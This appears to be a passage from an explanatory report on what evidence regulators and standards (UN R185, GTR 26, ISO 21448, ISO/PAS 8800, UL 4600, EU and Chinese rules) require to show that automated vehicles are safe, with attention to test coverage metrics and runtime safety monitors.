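The record also cannot show how many crashes a monitor causes. Front-to-rear collisions account for 73 of Waymo's 156 injury crashes, and they fell by only 48 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Some of the 73 may have followed needless braking, but the published totals do not separate those from crashes in which another driver failed to stop.

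To isolate the monitor's effect, a developer would have to publish every intervention and estimate what would have happened without it. Terrosi and colleagues could make this comparison by replaying each trip exactly in a simulator. Real traffic cannot be replayed, so the estimate would depend on a model of how other road users would have reacted.

Decisions made outside the car also affect the crash record. When Waymo stops freeway service or keeps cars off roads that may flood, it reduces their exposure to danger without improving the controller or the monitor. The record is therefore evidence for the safety of the whole service on the surface streets where it now runs, with its present staff and restrictions. If Waymo lifts a restriction, the cars will meet situations that they did not encounter in the earlier miles.

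## What evidence do regulators and standards require?

A company with a new driving system has no road record like Waymo's, so an authority must judge the system mainly from tests and arguments. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle rules voted for UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26), which set out what this evidence must contain. Both require broad testing across the operational design domain (ODD), but neither specifies how much coverage is enough.

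### Two texts, two dates

The same working group drafted R185 and GTR 26 under different treaties. R185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals, while GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

R185 is due to enter into force around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object within six months of the treaty notice of 30 July. In that notice, the United Nations (2026) still calls the regulation a draft. If too few members object, it counts as adopted and enters into force the same day. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) also gives January 2027, whereas UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote.

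The June vote established GTR 26, but no manufacturer has to follow it until a country writes it into its national rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to begin that process. A member that then finds it cannot adopt the text only has to notify the UN in writing and explain why.

### What R185 requires on coverage

The manufacturer must submit a safety case showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The authority that approves the vehicle reviews the safety case under R185, while some countries may use a designated assessor instead under GTR 26, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, a set of company procedures covering the product's whole life.

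Foretellix, a company that sells tools for measuring coverage, quotes the relevant paragraphs of the regulation in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. They include these duties:

- The manufacturer explains how it chose scenarios to give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and states its method, metrics and targets (paragraph 7.3.2.16(a)).
- The chosen scenarios include some in which the vehicle has to start a fallback response (7.3.2.14).
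- Assessors check that virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the claims in the safety case (8.3.2.1.2).
- The test evidence gives reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions and events, including some at and beyond the edge of the ODD (8.3.1.4(g)).

The manufacturer therefore proposes both the metric and the target, and the assessor decides whether they are reasonable. In the earlier example with ten parameters and ten bins each, a manufacturer could choose "every bin has a test" as its metric and 100 per cent as its target, then reach it with ten simulations. Any competent assessor would reject that, but the regulation contains no figure for how much coverage is enough.

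Foretellix's commentary is stricter than the wording it quotes. Foretellix concludes that miles driven are not evidence, although real-world testing is one of the three kinds that assessors must consider. It also reads Annex 7 as requiring two measures of coverage, one for the scenarios tested and one for the driving skills the vehicle showed in them, but the annex's wording is only that coverage "can be measured" on both. The second measure would help, because a metric that counts only scenarios counts a crash the same as a safe run.

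Assessing the three kinds of test together lets a manufacturer use evidence from one to fill gaps in another. For example, a manufacturer whose simulator models wet roads badly can test braking in the rain on a track. But a combined score can hide how weak the evidence is for a particular scenario. If simulation covers 90 per cent of the chosen boxes and track tests cover the other 10 per cent, total coverage is 100 per cent, but nine-tenths of it depends on the simulator's fidelity. Qualifying the simulator, for example under ISO/PAS 34506, is then as important as the coverage score. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an amendment to the GTR proposed two weeks before the vote would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of every simulation toolchain.

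Regulators have not fully settled which situations count as foreseeable. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". One annex already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

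### Evidence after approval

Japan's representative, who co-chairs the working group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on the safety case, the safety management system and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers must keep measuring and reporting how their vehicles perform, and each vehicle must have a data recorder.

The draft GTR distinguished "significant" from "critical" occurrences, using thresholds such as an injury that needs medical attention or a vehicle that has to be towed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected in comments to NHTSA that these thresholds would cover someone who gets a bandage at a pharmacy and a car immobilised by a damaged sensor. The thresholds can also miss serious errors. The injury and towing thresholds alone would not have flagged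 the Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, because the company knew of no collisions.

### Does a monitor reduce what the UN rules demand?

The coverage paragraphs treat the driving system as a whole, without separating out its learned components, so using a simplex architecture does not automatically reduce the evidence required.

A manufacturer might still get a vehicle with incompletely tested learned components through the safety case, because assessors compare test coverage with what the manufacturer claims. It could claim little about the safety of the learned controller and much more about the monitor and fallback. It would then need evidence that the monitor's sensors work in fog, that other road users stay within the assumed limits, and that the fallback can bring the car to a safe state. The proposed GTR amendments also cover how a manufacturer describes the vehicle's response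 to failures, including fallback operation, redundancy and the use of diverse systems, so a simplex design would clearly be relevant to the safety case.

Some of the GTR's driving requirements resemble the premises and conclusions of simplex proofs. Under the draft that the Alliance reviewed, the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", which is close to the "legal safety" that Pek and colleagues prove for a modelled car. The Alliance called this requirement unachievable because sensors can be blocked and other people behave unpredictably, and the proof's premises fail in those same situations.

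The draft also required a car to stay where it is after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 would have broken this rule by pulling over. It could have obeyed the rule without locating the pedestrian, because it only needed to detect that it had hit something, which it did. The Alliance replies that in parts of the United States help may take a long time to arrive. A safety proof for the fallback would then have to cover a car stopped in a live lane for that long.

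### What the standards add

Developers usually take their methods from technical standards, and these differ in how much credit they allow for a monitor.

**ISO 21448**, the source of the test-distance formula described earlier, sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce known hazardous scenarios by changing the design, and look for unknown ones through exploratory tests and road driving. They set and justify an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) says that the standard requires developers to specify edge cases, but that writing a comprehensive set by hand is infeasible.

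A verified monitor makes the vehicle more likely to pass the distance test but does not shorten the test. To shorten it, the developer has to split the risk, as in the emergency-braking example. If the monitor and fallback prevent nine in ten controller failures, the controller needs only a tenth of the failure-free distance. But the developer must support the nine-in-ten figure with separate evidence, and nobody can measure it directly in unknown scenarios.

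**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI from those of the vehicle, then support them with evidence about the AI's data, design, tests and operation. A monitor can count as an architectural measure, which may let the developer set a less demanding requirement for the network, but the developer still needs evidence that the network meets that requirement.

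**UL 4600** is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), both UL 4600 and ISO 21448 define frameworks for choosing and measuring coverage. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for road performance. A developer may argue that a monitor makes some failures of the learned component harmless, but the argument must address failures that the monitor and the component might share.

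**ASTM F3269**, an aviation standard written for runtime assurance, gives the clearest credit for this kind of architecture. Developers hold the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions to the level of assurance that the hazard requires, but the complex function being monitored need not reach that level. This works well when the hazard is the ground or the edge of an airspace, whose position the monitor can get from a map. A car's monitor has to detect moving hazards with sensors, so a carmaker who used the same argument would still have to justify its assumptions about sensors and traffic.

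Even in aviation, the credit depends on having a suitable monitor. When developers must assure the learned function itself, the European aviation regulator EASA expects them to show that their data and parameters cover the ODD completely and representatively. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) points out that EASA's guidance does not specify how to quantify completeness or representativeness.

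### Europe, China and the United States

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already set rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Union. Its original version suggested a numerical target for risk rather than coverage, one death per 10 million hours of operation, but manufacturers could use another criterion if they justified it. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly takes 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, more than three times what Waymo had driven by March 2026. A numerical risk target is therefore useful for judging a fleet in service, but it doesn't establish what evidence is enough before approval.

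China has gone further in prescribing tests. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, appeared in August 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027, as Xiao reported in the interview with Sifakis. China's industry ministry told the Beijing Daily (2026) that the standard covers the GTR's core technical content and adds more detailed requirements for two levels of automation. It also adds uniform test scenarios to the virtual, track and road tests.

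Uniform test scenarios prevent a manufacturer from choosing only easy tests, and they let the authority compare vehicles. But manufacturers can train and tune their systems for scenarios they know in advance. Passing then provides little evidence of how a vehicle performs in other scenarios, so uniform scenarios work best as a minimum requirement.

The United States supported GTR 26, but no US authority approves vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which by law must be objective and measurable. The Alliance backed the GTR but doubts that its benchmark, "a competent and careful human driver", is objective and measurable. It also argues that the GTR's requirements for a safety case and a safety management system regulate a company's internal processes, which federal vehicle standards traditionally do not.

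Until NHTSA completes a national rulemaking, GTR 26 does not impose a test-coverage requirement on American manufacturers. Consumer Reports (2026) notes that the GTR's central term, "unreasonable risk", is already in the US legal definition of vehicle safety. In practice, NHTSA mostly acts on such risks after they appear on the road, as it did with Waymo's recalls. NHTSA has also studied how 81 existing safety standards could apply to automated vehicles, but adapting standards for mirrors or brake pedals does not show whether the software can drive.

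### Flexible duty or missing pass mark?

It makes sense to let manufacturers choose their metric because R185 applies to cars, buses and trucks, and to uses from motorway driving to complex city streets. Tests of a shuttle on one fixed route might cover nearly every combination of conditions it will meet, which would be impossible for a city robotaxi. The AAMVA (2026), an association of American motor vehicle administrators, supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones for GTR 26.

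A regulator who looks only at how much disturbance a model tolerates can also miss differences in how severe its errors are. *When and How Severely* (2026) measured how much disturbance a learned driving model tolerated before its path errors exceeded a set limit. The model tolerated the same amount for passing manoeuvres and stop signals, but its errors tended to be mild for passing manoeuvres and severe for stop signals.

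The Alliance wants flexibility, but it also complained that the GTR's validation requirements gave no clear benchmark for "sufficient" and feared that testing could be endless. Without a benchmark, an assessor with little time or expertise could also accept too little evidence. Under the 1958 agreement, that mistake would spread because other members recognise the approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Switzerland asked whether the draft's rules on an authority's competence also applied to countries receiving an approval. The British representative answered that they applied only to the country granting it.

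Guidance could narrow the differences between assessors, but it will arrive after R185 is due to enter into force. The UN's interpretation document may be adopted in March 2027, about two months after that date, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The document is also unlikely to contain a binding figure. Under one proposed clarification, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, its examples would not be compulsory and assessors should judge each safety case on its own merits. The working group has listed the safety-case requirements and mutual recognition for further work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

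The critics are right that an undefined target can let weak evidence through, but so can a fixed percentage. If R185 required 95 per cent coverage, a manufacturer could reach it by widening its bins, as in the stopped-car example. An assessor learns more by asking how much real driving falls in the untested part, how often the vehicle might fail there, and what evidence supports both answers. R185's coverage paragraphs allow these questions but do not require them.
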